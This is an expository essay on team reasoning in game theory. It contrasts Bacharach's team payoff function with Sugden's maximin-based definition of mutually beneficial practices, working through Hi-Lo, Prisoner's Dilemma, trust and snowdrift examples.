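# Mutual Advantage or Total Payoff: Two Definitions of a Team's Goal

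## Why a team needs a definition of its goal

Team reasoning is a way of deciding in which each member of a group works out which combination of actions is best for the group, then does her part in it. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory separately in the 1990s because standard game theory could not explain some very simple cases of people acting together. David Hodgson had already used a version of the idea in moral philosophy in 1967, as had Donald Regan in 1980.

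Theorists broadly agree on this outline but disagree about what "best for the group" means when the members want different things. A team might try to maximize its members' total payoff, or it might accept only outcomes from which every member gains.

### The Hi-Lo game

*Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) defines a game as any interaction in which two or more people choose what to do, the outcome depends on all their choices, and each person has consistent preferences among the possible outcomes. A joint action, which game theorists call a strategy profile, consists of one action for each player. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much a player wants each outcome. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so adding 5 to all of Player 1's payoffs, or doubling them, doesn't change the game, even if Player 2's payoffs stay the same. This makes it hard to justify adding different players'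 payoffs together.

Game theorists have traditionally used payoffs to represent a player's overall preferences, including any concern for other people. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) instead uses payoffs to measure each player's own interests as she judges them, and leaves open whether she acts on those interests.

In the Hi-Lo game, two players choose between Hi and Lo at the same time, without talking. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

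| | Player 2 chooses Hi | Player 2 chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two friends who lose each other in a shopping mall play something like this game if there are two obvious places to meet and one is more convenient. In another example from Colman and Gold, fire has trapped two children in one room and a third in another. Two neighbours break in at different points, and they can rescue anyone only if both go straight to the same room.

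Almost everyone sees that both players should choose Hi, but it is hard to say why. A player who reasons individually asks what she should do, given what she expects the other player to do. If Player 1 is sure that Player 2 will choose Hi, her best response is Hi, which gives her 2 instead of 0. If she is sure that he will choose Lo, her best response is Lo, which gives her 1 instead of 0. If she thinks he will choose Hi with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 2*p* from Hi and 1 − *p* from Lo, so Hi is better whenever *p* is above 1/3.

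So she needs a value for *p*, but she has no way to get one. Player 2 knows the same table and faces the same question. Each player has a reason to choose Hi only if they expect the other to choose it. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this a vicious circle.

Hi-Lo has three Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action in which no player would gain by changing only her own action. (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are two of them. The third is in mixed strategies, which means that the players choose by chance with set probabilities. If each player chooses Hi with probability 1/3 and Lo with probability 2/3, neither can do better by switching. They both choose Hi one time in nine and both choose Lo four times in nine, so each gets 2/3 on average, which is less than each would get if both always chose Lo.

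The obvious repairs don't work. One is to assume that Player 1, knowing nothing about Player 2, treats his two actions as equally likely, which makes Hi worth 1 to her and Lo only 1/2. This leads to a contradiction, because Player 2 can follow the same argument, predict that she will choose Hi, and choose Hi himself with certainty. Nor is it enough that (Hi, Hi) stands out. As Gold and Colman explain, a conspicuous combination gives a player a reason to do her part only if she already has some reason to expect the other to do his. In their 1988 theory of how players select among equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added an axiom that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone. They admitted it was a stopgap, and Harsanyi later dropped it.

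Real people usually choose Hi. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, cite experiments with two versions of the game, in which matching on Hi paid each player 10 and matching on Lo paid 9 or 1. People chose Hi more than 90 per cent of the time. A theory of imperfect rationality can explain this, for instance by supposing that players expect each other to pick at random. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, find it unsatisfactory to explain the choice by defects in people's reasoning when the game is so transparent. Their objection rests on an intuition that most people seem to share. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, thought it ironic that game theory, which is central to the modern understanding of coordination, has no straightforward explanation of some of the simplest forms of coordination.

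### Asking what we should do

Team reasoning changes the question from "What should I do?" to "What should we do?". Gold and Sugden write it out as an argument that any member of a group can go through. With the symbols kept and the wording simplified, it runs:

1. I am a member of the group S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S, meaning that she thinks of the group as a single agent with a single objective.
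3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants the value of U to be as large as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that one joint action, A, gives a larger U than any other.
5. So I should choose my part of A.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. U is a payoff function for the group. It assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the group wants more.

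In Hi-Lo the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so it is natural to let U equal the payoff they share. (Hi, Hi) then scores 2, (Lo, Lo) scores 1 and the mismatches score 0. Each player concludes that she should choose Hi, and she doesn't have to guess *p* first. She relies instead on a belief about how the other player reasons and what he wants for the pair, and his choice of Hi follows from that belief. Individual reasoners can have the corresponding belief about each other's rationality, but they can't infer from it what the other will choose.

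If S has only one member, the argument becomes ordinary individual reasoning, which Gold and Sugden therefore treat as a special case. If two joint actions tie for the largest U, the argument's fourth step is false, so the argument doesn't determine which action to choose.

The theory also bears on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the trouble is of another kind. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, use these payoffs:

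| | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Individual reasoning gives a definite answer here. D gives a player a higher payoff than C whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), so (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would prefer (C, C). Moving from (D, D) to (C, C) is a Pareto improvement, which means it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Moving from (Lo, Lo) to (Hi, Hi) in Hi-Lo is also a Pareto improvement. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

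A player's maximin payoff is the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player who chooses D never gets less. In Hi-Lo it is 0 if she must pick a single action, because either action gives her 0 when the other player picks the opposite one. If she can randomise, she can guarantee herself an average of 2/3 by choosing Hi with probability 1/3.

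Gold and Sugden report that typically 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperate when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously and for money. Team reasoning can explain this cooperation. If U ranks (C, C) highest, a player who identifies with the pair concludes that she should cooperate, whereas she would defect if she reasoned only as an individual.

### Why new payoffs are not enough

Many game theorists would reject that account of cooperation. Ken Binmore, whom Gold and Sugden quote, called such arguments "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argued that if the payoffs in the table include everything a player cares about, D gives her a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a rational player chooses D. In his view, someone who cooperates must care about something the table leaves out, so the analyst should correct the payoffs and then apply ordinary game theory.

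This is often good advice for games that researchers describe in money. Karpus and Radzvilas imagine two people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs in pounds. The first wants only to maximise the second's money. The second wants money for himself but regards any unequal split as no better than getting nothing. If the payoffs in the table represent what the players care about, (C, C) is the only Nash equilibrium, and both cooperate by best-response reasoning. An observer who saw only the amounts in pounds might wrongly conclude that they had reasoned as a team.

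We cannot treat team reasoning in the same way, as a change in what each player wants, and Hi-Lo shows why. If each player cares only about the team, her payoffs become the team's ranking: 2 for (Hi, Hi), 1 for (Lo, Lo), and 0 for a mismatch. The table does not change, so (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are both still equilibria. Gold and Colman generalize the point. They let a player give weight λ to her own payoff and 1 − λ to the other player's, from complete egoism (λ = 1) to complete altruism (λ = 0). The two payoffs are equal in every cell of Hi-Lo, so the weighted average equals both of them and no value of λ changes the table.

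A dislike of inequality does not help either, because the players always receive equal payoffs in Hi-Lo. A wish to repay kindness also does not help, because when both players choose Lo, each is already doing the most she can for the other, given the other's choice.

Changing the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma solves only part of the players' problem. Gold and Sugden work through a version in which mutual cooperation pays 8 each, mutual defection pays 6 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players instead receive the average of the two payoffs in each cell, mutual cooperation is worth 8 to each, mutual defection 6, and the mismatched outcomes 5. This is essentially a Hi-Lo game, although mismatches pay 5 instead of 0, with one equilibrium at cooperation and a worse one at defection. The players now want the same outcome, but still have no individual reason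 to expect each other to cooperate. They also need what Gold and Sugden call an agency transformation, in which the pair chooses as a unit instead of each player choosing separately.

One can still contrive payoffs that favour Hi. If each player gets 1 when both choose Hi and 0 otherwise, Hi never does worse than Lo and sometimes does better. But players with those payoffs no longer care whether they match on Lo or fail to match, so they are not playing Hi-Lo. The same method could reproduce the predictions of any theory, by giving each player a payoff of 1 for doing what the theory predicts and 0 otherwise. That such payoffs can be constructed therefore seems a poor reason to think that team reasoning is a matter of payoffs.

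### Where the team's goal has to be specified

Hi-Lo provides a good argument for team reasoning, but it is almost useless for identifying a team's goal. (Hi, Hi) is the best outcome for both players, so any Paretian goal selects it, where a Paretian goal ranks one outcome above another whenever it is better for someone and worse for no one. (Hi, Hi) also has the largest total payoff (4, against 2 for matching on Lo), the best result for whoever does worst (2 against 1), and the largest gain that both players make over their maximin payoffs (also 2 against 1). The 90 per cent who choose Hi could have any of these goals in mind.

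In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Paretian team must prefer (C, C) to (D, D), but the Pareto principle does not rank (C, C) against the outcome in which Player 1 defects alone, since she prefers 3 to 2. Gold and Sugden therefore assume that the team treats its members symmetrically and ranks mutual cooperation above one-sided defection. They think this is natural because each player would rather have 2 for certain than a coin toss between 3 and 0. Most people would grant this assumption, but it concerns the team's goal and does not follow from the idea of reasoning as a team. Gold (2014) states in *Team reasoning and cooperation* that a group agent must have some objective, but that the basic idea of team reasoning places no constraint on what it is.

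The gap widens in mixed-motive games, in which players share some interests and conflict over others. In the Three-Project Game, two players each pick one of three projects, and get nothing unless they pick the same one. Project X gives 10 to the first player and 4 to the second, Y gives 3 and 10, and Z gives 6 and 6. Both players would rather agree on any project than fail to agree, but X is best for the first player and Y for the second. No project is a Pareto improvement on another, so the players can no longer follow the instruction "Do what is best for us". X has the largest total, while Z gives the most to whoever is worse off. If one player tries to maximize the total and the other tries to maximize the worse-off member's payoff, they pick different projects and both get 0, even though each has reasoned correctly as a member of the team.

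Researchers who want to test the theory face the same difficulty. Karpus and Gold point out that an experiment on whether people team reason also tests whether the experimenter has correctly specified the team's goal. If participants in the Three-Project Game chose Z, that could count for or against team reasoning, depending on which goal the experimenter had assumed they had.

*Team Reasoning*, Natalie Gold's survey of the theory's open questions, describes two families of answers to the question of what a team's goal is. In the first, the team has a utility function, as an individual does, and the theorist must say how to trade one member's interests against another's. Bacharach's team payoff function is the leading example. In the second, team reasoning is a form of cooperation or bargaining, and the theorist must say which outcomes the members would agree to, as Sugden does when he asks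 for a practice from which everyone gains.

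## Bacharach's team payoff function

Michael Bacharach thought that a group can have objectives in the same sense as a person, and he represented both with payoff functions. He published the theory in a 1999 article and developed it in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden assembled from his papers after his death. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, restate the 1999 version formally. Bacharach starts with the players, actions and individual payoffs of an ordinary game. He then adds a set of teams, where a team is any group of players, and gives each team its own payoff function, U. On any occasion each player acts for exactly one team, which may be just herself.

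This formal structure does not connect a team's payoff function U to its members' own payoffs. Bacharach treated that connection as a separate question and answered it cautiously.

### What Bacharach required of U

Bacharach requires at least that the team payoff function U be Paretian, meaning that U(A) > U(B) whenever joint action A is better than joint action B for someone and worse for no one. Alessandra Smerilli, an economist whose doctoral thesis reviews Bacharach's published and unpublished writings, gives a weaker version that requires only U(A) ≥ U(B). A function that gave every joint action the same number would satisfy the weaker version but couldn't pick out Hi in the Hi-Lo game, so Bacharach's solution to Hi-Lo needs the strict version.

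It is not entirely clear how firm the condition is. Smerilli presents it as something U must satisfy, while Gold reads it as a testable hypothesis about what people want when they think as a group. On Gold's reading, a group that pursued a goal even though doing so made every member worse off would refute the hypothesis, but its members would still be reasoning as a team.

Bacharach also offered a hypothesis about fairness, which Gold quotes. It covers only players who know nothing about each other beyond the payoff table, such as strangers in a laboratory. He expected their U to include principles of fairness like those in John Nash's bargaining theory, which selects the agreement with the largest product of the players' gains. He did not specify the principles or give a formula.

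The condition does not rule out losses to individual members. When one member loses and another gains, U may rank the change either way. Bacharach thought that identifying with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for the cause, so he accepted in principle that a team's goal might make some members worse off.

### What the Paretian condition settles

Every Paretian U ranks (Hi, Hi) highest in Hi-Lo. To apply the Paretian condition, we need only each player's own ranking of the outcomes, so we don't have to compare one player's gains with the other's.

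In the Three-Project Game, the Paretian condition ranks the three matches, X (10, 4), Y (3, 10) and Z (6, 6), above the six mismatches but allows any ranking of X, Y and Z. The table shows three functions that satisfy it.

| U | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the payoffs | **14** | 13 | 12 |
| 0.4 × Player 1's payoff + 0.6 × Player 2's | 6.4 | **7.2** | 6 |
| The lower payoff + 1/100 of the sum | 4.14 | 3.13 | **6.12** |

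Suppose U is a weighted sum, with weight *w* on Player 1's payoff and 1 − *w* on Player 2's. Then X scores 4 + 6*w*, Y scores 10 − 7*w*, and Z always scores 6. X is best when *w* is above 6/13 (about 0.46), and Y is best when *w* is below it. No choice of weights makes Z best, because the higher of X's and Y's scores is lowest where they tie, at about 6.8. A team that chooses Z must therefore care about something other than a total, weighted or not, such as how the worse-off member does.

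Pacuit and Roy give a stronger version of the Paretian requirement, in which every Pareto-efficient joint action is among those the team likes best. X, Y and Z would then tie, so the players would have no instruction to follow.

### The sum and the average

The sum is popular partly because it ranks every pair of joint actions. The average is the sum divided by the number of members, so it gives the same ranking as long as the team's membership stays fixed.

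Bacharach used the average in his 1999 article only as an illustration. Smerilli adopts it "for concreteness" and adds that any Paretian function would leave her main conclusions unchanged. As Gold explains, the psychologists Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose designed an experiment around Bacharach's later suggestion that team reasoners aim for outcomes that are better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium. They then pointed out that in their games these outcomes also had the largest total. None of this is an argument that a team ought to maximize the sum, or that real teams do.

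One of Smerilli's examples shows what the sum leaves out.

| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Up | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Down | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |

(Up, Left) and (Down, Left) both have an average of 2.5, so a team that maximizes the average is indifferent between them. Smerilli suggests that the players could break the tie by asking which outcome would also hold up if each player reasoned individually. (Up, Left) is a Nash equilibrium, whereas at (Down, Left) each player would gain by switching alone. Her test therefore selects (Up, Left), the less equal outcome. A team that gave even slight weight to equality would have chosen (Down, Left) without needing a tie-break.

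The sum also requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one player's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Smerilli notes that Bacharach assumed such comparisons were possible. Sugden argues that any U that assigns a value to every joint action, across a reasonably wide range of games, requires them too, because it must determine when a gain to one member outweighs a loss to another.

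### How someone comes to identify with a group

A player adopts U only if she identifies with the group, which Bacharach considered a matter of psychology. He used the word "frame" for the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation. If the concept "we" comes to mind, she thinks of the pair as a single agent and reasons accordingly. Gold and Sugden report that he often compared this to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Similarly, a player may see the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem for her or for the pair, and she doesn't choose which. Bacharach also thought that a person might switch between the two views but could not hold both at once.

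He had a hypothesis about which games bring "we" to mind. Smerilli sets out its three parts:

- Both players prefer one outcome to another.
- Neither can be sure of reaching the better outcome alone, but they can reach it together.
- Individual reasoning could leave them with the worse one.

Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma both fit this description. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may notice that her partner could double-cross her, by defecting because he expects her to cooperate. Bacharach thought that noticing this might stop her from identifying with the pair, so he expected the Prisoner's Dilemma to prompt team reasoning less reliably than Hi-Lo.

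If identification is something that happens to people, it is hard to ask whether it is rational. Bacharach held that an action is rational only relative to some agent's goals, so we have to know who the agent is before we can assess the action. He could therefore say only that it is rational for a player to do her part if she identifies with the group and wants U to be as large as possible. The philosopher Susan Hurley went further. She thought that a person can choose to act as part of a group because she sees that it could bring about outcomes she prefers to anything she could achieve alone. Gold replies that if Hurley means the person's individual goals, she needs to explain why those should take priority over the group's. Gold and Colman think that attempts to show that identifying is itself rational face problems that probably can't be overcome, and they find it more promising to base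 the case for identifying on morality.

### Pursuing U when others may not

Once a player identifies with the group, she takes U as her goal and keeps it even if other members don't share it. Sugden disagrees, because he thinks a team reasoner needs assurance that the others will do their part. He shows why this matters with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that he calls the Dilemma Game. The sum of the payoffs is in brackets.

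| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 (2) | −1, 2 (1) |
| Player 1 defects | 2, −1 (1) | 0, 0 (0) |

Suppose that U is the sum of the players' payoffs and that Player 1 has identified with the pair. Her cooperation adds 1 to U whether Player 2 cooperates (raising it from 1 to 2) or defects (raising it from 0 to 1), so she should cooperate even if she is almost certain that he will defect. In that case, she will very probably get −1 while he gets 2. Sugden objects that this leaves no room for reciprocity as a motive for cooperating.

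But this result depends on defining U as the sum of the payoffs. If U were the lower of the two payoffs, cooperating with a defector would reduce U from 0 to −1, and a player who expected defection would defect too. Bacharach left open how U ranks one-sided defection against mutual defection, so the example is a stronger objection to the sum than to his theory. Part of Sugden's complaint applies under any U. Bacharach's team reasoner cares about her partner's likely behaviour only because it affects what she can achieve for the team, and whether he is doing his share does not otherwise matter to her.

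In many games, the best choice for the team depends on how reliable the other members are. Bacharach modelled these cases with what he called circumspect team reasoning. Each player identifies with the group with probability ω (omega), independently of the others. Bacharach assumed that anyone who identifies also knows ω, because a person who comes to see a problem as "ours" gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. The team then chooses a protocol, which gives each player an instruction that only those who identify will follow. The best protocol has the highest expected U, given that the players who don't identify reason individually.

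Gold and Sugden apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Let U be the average payoff. A player who doesn't identify with the team will defect. If the protocol is for both players to cooperate, then both, one or neither will do so, depending on who identifies.

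| Who identifies | Probability | U |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | ω² | 8 |
| Only one player | 2ω(1 − ω) | 5 |
| Neither player | (1 − ω)² | 6 |

If the protocol is for both players to defect, U is always 6. A protocol for both to cooperate raises U by 2 when both players identify with the team and lowers it by 1 when only one does. It is therefore better on average if 2ω² is greater than 2ω(1 − ω), which is true when ω is above 1/2. With ω at 0.8, the cooperative protocol has an expected U of 6.96. With ω at 0.3, its expected U is 5.76, and the team does better if everyone defects. A protocol for just one player to cooperate has an expected U of 6 − ω, which is always worse than 6.

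This calculation is made from the team's point of view, before anyone knows who will identify. A player who has already identified knows that at least one of the two players has, so she might instead compare 8ω + 5(1 − ω) with 6. Cooperation is then better whenever ω is above 1/3. Bacharach used the earlier point of view, which seems reasonable for a rule addressed to both players, since either might turn out to be the only one who follows it.

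The threshold also depends on the team's U. If U is the lower payoff instead of the average, it falls to 0 when only one player cooperates, and cooperation is worthwhile only if ω is above 6/7. Both functions rank mutual cooperation first, so they agree when everyone is sure to identify with the team. When that is uncertain, the team needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and the Paretian condition provides only a partial ranking.

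Bacharach used the model to explain why some people cooperate in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas while many others defect, and why each group finds its own choice obvious. Those for whom "we" comes to mind cooperate, and the rest defect. Some cooperators will meet defectors and do badly, as happens in experiments. With further assumptions, the model rules out some rates of cooperation. In the example above, if U is the average and players judge ω correctly, everyone who identifies cooperates when ω is above 1/2 and nobody does when it is below. The proportion of cooperators would then be zero or more than half, so a stable rate of 30 per cent would count against this combination of assumptions.

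The theory takes ω as given. Bacharach called this an important gap and suggested that ω might rise with the harmony of the players' interests. Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo later measured harmony by the correlation between the players' payoffs across a game's outcomes, which is 1 in Hi-Lo and −0.8 in the Dilemma Game. Smerilli reports their claim that this measure predicts cooperation well. But the correlation is only an index of harmony and doesn't give a circumspect reasoner the probability they need.

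### Regan's moral version

Donald Regan's 1980 version of team reasoning is a theory of what people morally ought to do. An act utilitarian does whatever has the best consequences for everyone, given how others behave. If two act utilitarians both choose Lo in Hi-Lo, each is doing the best they can given the other's choice, so neither has acted wrongly by that standard. Under Regan's alternative, cooperative utilitarianism, each person should join with whoever else is willing to cooperate, and together they should produce the best consequences possible given what the non-cooperators do. Two cooperative utilitarians would therefore choose Hi.

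As Gold and Sugden describe Regan's theory, the group is everyone, the team is the set of cooperative utilitarians, and U measures the overall good. People outside the team still count fully in U. Bacharach called this reasoning "restricted" because the members know exactly who will not take part and do the best they can without them. A cooperative utilitarian who counts payoffs as welfare cooperates in the Dilemma Game even with someone who is certain to defect, because that raises the total from 0 to 1. In the game with payoffs of 8 and 6, she defects against such a player because cooperating alone would reduce the total from 12 to 10.

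Regan's theory therefore specifies which group a person should identify with and what she should maximize, neither of which Bacharach's theory specifies. It also gives a moral argument for maximizing the sum of payoffs, which Bacharach's examples lack. But that argument comes from utilitarianism, and someone who rejects utilitarianism can reason as a team member without accepting the argument.

### Team preferences that do not come from individual ones

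The sum and the Paretian condition both start from what each member wants as an individual. Sugden questioned this starting point in "Team preferences" (2000). He held that a person's preferences depend on how she frames a decision, including whether she sees it as hers or as the team's. A family planning a holiday may begin from what "we" like to do, without first combining what each person would choose alone. On this view, a team can have its own preferences, which need not be a function of its members' individual preferences.

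Pacuit and Roy present the same choice between deriving a team's preferences from its members' and taking them as basic. They warn that the first approach runs into impossibility theorems. The best known, Kenneth Arrow's, shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a few apparently mild conditions at once. They give *The Economist*, which publishes its articles unsigned, as an example of a group with its own objectives. Its former editor Geoffrey Crowther said that anonymity made the editor the servant of something greater than himself.

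Sugden's approach avoids adding up different people's payoffs, but it makes the theory much harder to apply. An observer can no longer tell from a payoff table what the team wants. Two colleagues in the Three-Project Game might choose Y because it is the kind of work their group does, which the payoffs would not show. Even the Paretian condition could fail, if a family went walking together when each member would individually have preferred a city. The approach also has little to offer in the situation Bacharach's fairness hypothesis was about, where two strangers know only each other's payoffs, because they have no shared preferences to begin from.

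Sugden later returned to individual interests, but not to a team payoff function. By 2014 he was arguing that intending each member's benefit is different from intending the benefit of the team as a single entity, and that only the first is really cooperative.

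## Sugden's definition: a practice from which everyone gains

The definition Sugden proposed in 2014 picks out the joint actions from which every member gains. It does not rank these actions and has no team payoff function.

To decide whether a player gains, we need a reference point to compare her payoff with. Sugden uses the player's maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself. In a two-player game, a joint action s is a mutually beneficial practice if and only if each player i gets strictly more from it than her maximin payoff, that is, uᵢ(s) > mᵢ, where uᵢ(s) is her payoff from s and mᵢ is her maximin payoff.

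The test compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so we don't have to compare payoffs between players. Sugden also leaves out random choices between actions, so we need to know only how each player ranks the outcomes, not how large the payoffs are.

There are two possible reasons to use the maximin payoff as the baseline for measuring gains. A follower of Thomas Hobbes might say that if a person can be sure of getting something whatever others do, it can't be a product of cooperation. Alternatively, we could read the rules of the game as describing what people may rightfully do, instead of what they are able to do. In a model of trade where everyone may keep what they already own, a person's maximin payoff is the value to her of keeping what she owns, so she gains from a trade only if she prefers it to not trading.

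### Trust, markets and confidence tricks

Sugden developed the definition with three small games in mind. In each, player A first chooses whether to hold or send. If he holds, the game ends. If he sends, player B chooses whether to return or keep. Payoffs are written with A's first.

| | A holds | A sends, B returns | A sends, B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −1, 5 |
| Market Game | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
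| Confidence Game | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | −5, 0 |

In the Trust Game, sending is like A investing one unit of money in a project that yields a net surplus of four. B can give A his unit back and split the surplus, or she can keep everything. If both players are self-interested and know this about each other, A expects B to keep, so he holds. In practice, some people send and some of their partners return.

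Every player's maximin payoff is 0 in all three games. A can guarantee 0 by holding. B can't be sure of more than 0, because A might hold, but she always has an action that never gives her less. So (send, return) is the only mutually beneficial practice in the Trust Game and in the Market Game. The Confidence Game has none, since B loses 2 if she returns and A loses 5 if B keeps.

The Confidence Game is a problem for a common explanation of trustworthiness, that people feel guilty about disappointing others' expectations. In both this game and the Trust Game, A shows by sending that he expects B to return. But in the Confidence Game, B could reasonably think that he is trying to trick her and that she owes him nothing. The difference seems to be that in the Trust Game B also gains from the arrangement.

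In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin proposed another explanation, that people respond to kindness with kindness. In his theory, an act is kind only if it lowers the payoff of the person who does it and raises someone else's. Suppose both players are certain that B will return. Sending then raises A's own payoff from 0 to 2, so it isn't kind. B has no kindness to reciprocate, so she keeps. The players therefore can't both be certain that A will send and B will return, a result that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2023), in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit*, call the Paradox of Trust. Other economists have changed Rabin's definition so that A's sending counts as kind, but Isoni and colleagues report that the change has counter-intuitive implications and no convincing psychological rationale.

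Sugden avoids the paradox by dropping the idea that B repays a sacrifice. In his account, each player sees (send, return) as something they do together that benefits them both. In the abstract of his talk *Reciprocity as mutual benefit*, he accordingly defines reciprocity as playing one's expected part in mutually beneficial interactions. A can trust B while expecting to profit from sending, and B can repay that trust by returning.

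The Market Game describes an ordinary purchase. A baker hands a customer a loaf, and she can pay or run out of the shop. Running would probably leave her worse off, because someone might catch her and the baker would refuse to serve her again. Self-interest is therefore enough to produce (send, return).

Sugden still counts the purchase as a mutually beneficial practice, and here he differs from Bacharach. In Bacharach's account, players come to think as "we" when they can together improve on an outcome that individual reasoning might produce. But in the Market Game, two self-interested players who know each other to be rational already reach the best outcome for both. Sugden asks why we should treat individual reasoning as the norm and turn to team reasoning only when individual reasoning does badly. His maximin benchmark doesn't depend on what self-interested players would do, so a practice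 can be mutually beneficial even if self-interest would also have produced it.

This makes it hard to observe intentions for mutual benefit in markets. A customer who pays because paying suits her behaves the same way as one who means to do her part in a fair exchange. Sugden shows that customers could have the cooperative intention, but we would need other evidence to know how many do.

### When one member contributes nothing

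With three or more players, it isn't enough that everyone does better than her maximin payoff. Sugden shows this with the Snowdrift Game, in which three drivers, A, B and C, are stuck in the same snowdrift. Each can dig or wait. Digging a way out for one car frees them all, which is worth 4 to each driver. The work costs 6 in total, split equally among the drivers who dig.

| Number who dig | Payoff to each driver who digs | Payoff to each driver who waits |
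|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | – |

A driver who waits can't get less than 0, and one who digs might get −2, so each driver's maximin payoff is 0. If all three dig, they get 2 each. If A and B dig while C waits, the payoffs are (1, 1, 4). All three still do better than 0, but it would be odd to call this benefit mutual, because C gains from A and B's digging but contributes nothing to their gain.

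Sugden therefore defines a mutually beneficial practice, for any number of players, by two conditions. Condition 1 is that every player gets more than her maximin payoff. Condition 2 is that every subgroup of players benefits from the participation of everyone outside it. To check Condition 2 for a subgroup G, we assume that its members do their parts and find the lowest payoff each could get across everything the others might do. G benefits from the others' participation if at least one member gets more than her lowest payoff when everyone does their part. The definition also requires that no member gets less, but this is always true.

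Let G be A and B in the joint action (dig, dig, wait). If they both dig, each gets 1 if C waits and 2 if he digs, so the lowest payoff for each is 1. That is what (dig, dig, wait) gives them, so Condition 2 fails. With (dig, dig, dig), they each get 2 instead of 1, so they benefit from C's participation. Every other subgroup also benefits from the participation of the players outside it, so (dig, dig, dig) is a mutually beneficial practice.

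A and B might still decide to dig. If they assume C will wait, they face a two-player game in which digging gives them 1 each and neither can guarantee more than 0 alone. Digging is then a mutually beneficial practice for the two of them, and C free-rides.

In two-player games, Condition 1 implies Condition 2. A player's maximin payoff is at least as high as the lowest payoff she could get from doing her part of the practice. If the practice gives her more than her maximin payoff, it also gives her more than that lowest payoff, so she benefits from the other player's participation. With three or more players, neither condition implies the other.

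A practice can satisfy Condition 2 even if some players gain nothing from some of the others. Suppose A's digging helps only A and B, B's helps only B and C, and C's helps only C and A. A gets nothing from B's work, but every subgroup still gains from the participation of the rest, so the practice counts as mutual.

Condition 2 compares what C does with the worst he could do, so whether a practice satisfies it can depend on harmful options that nobody uses. Suppose C could also block the exit after A and B had dug it, so that each of them would lose 3 and gain nothing. Then (dig, dig, wait) satisfies Condition 2, because A and B are better off if C waits than if he blocks the exit. It is hard to see why the benefit should count as mutual just because C didn't sabotage them.

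### The Schema of Cooperative Team Reasoning

A player may recognize a mutually beneficial practice and still wonder whether to do her part in it. Sugden sets out an argument that she could use to decide, which he calls the Schema of Cooperative Team Reasoning. Let s be any joint action. With the wording simplified, the schema runs:

- P1: We have common reason to believe that s is a mutually beneficial practice.
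- P2: We have reciprocal reason to believe that each player will do her part of s.
- P3: We have reciprocal reason to believe that each player endorses this schema and acts on it.
- Conclusion: I should do my part of s, or take some other action that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as s would.

Common reason to believe is like common knowledge, but with reason to believe in place of knowledge. Reciprocal reason to believe is similar, but leaves out what a player has reason to believe about herself. Under P2, A therefore has reason to expect B to do her part and to think that B expects the same of him. P2 doesn't require A to predict his own choice, which he is still trying to settle. Two people who have always cooperated with each other in the Dilemma Game have good reason to expect cooperation next time, but each can still ask whether to cooperate.

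Sugden presents the schema as reasoning that a player might endorse, and says that anyone who endorses it takes it to be valid. He doesn't himself assert that it is valid. Endorsing the schema corresponds to identifying with a group in Bacharach's theory, but the commitment is conditional. Sugden compares it to signing a contract that takes effect only when both parties have signed. The first to sign has committed herself, but she doesn't have to do anything until the other signs.

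P2 already assures a player that the others will do their parts. Without P3, the reasoning would be what Sugden calls the Simple Schema, in which a player should do her part in a mutually beneficial practice whenever she can expect the others to do theirs. He thinks this is an intelligible moral principle, but that it doesn't involve acting together. If B follows it in the Trust Game and knows that A has sent, she should return regardless of why he sent. She is then following a rule about how to respond to other people's behaviour, so it is hard to describe her as repaying his trust. P3 adds her belief that A was reasoning as her partner.

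The two schemas can also lead to different actions. Suppose A cares only about his own payoff and is betting that B will return. P2 may be true, since B knows that A will send and that he expects her to return. But if B knows how A reasons, P3 is false. She should then return under the Simple Schema, but the full schema gives her no reason to.

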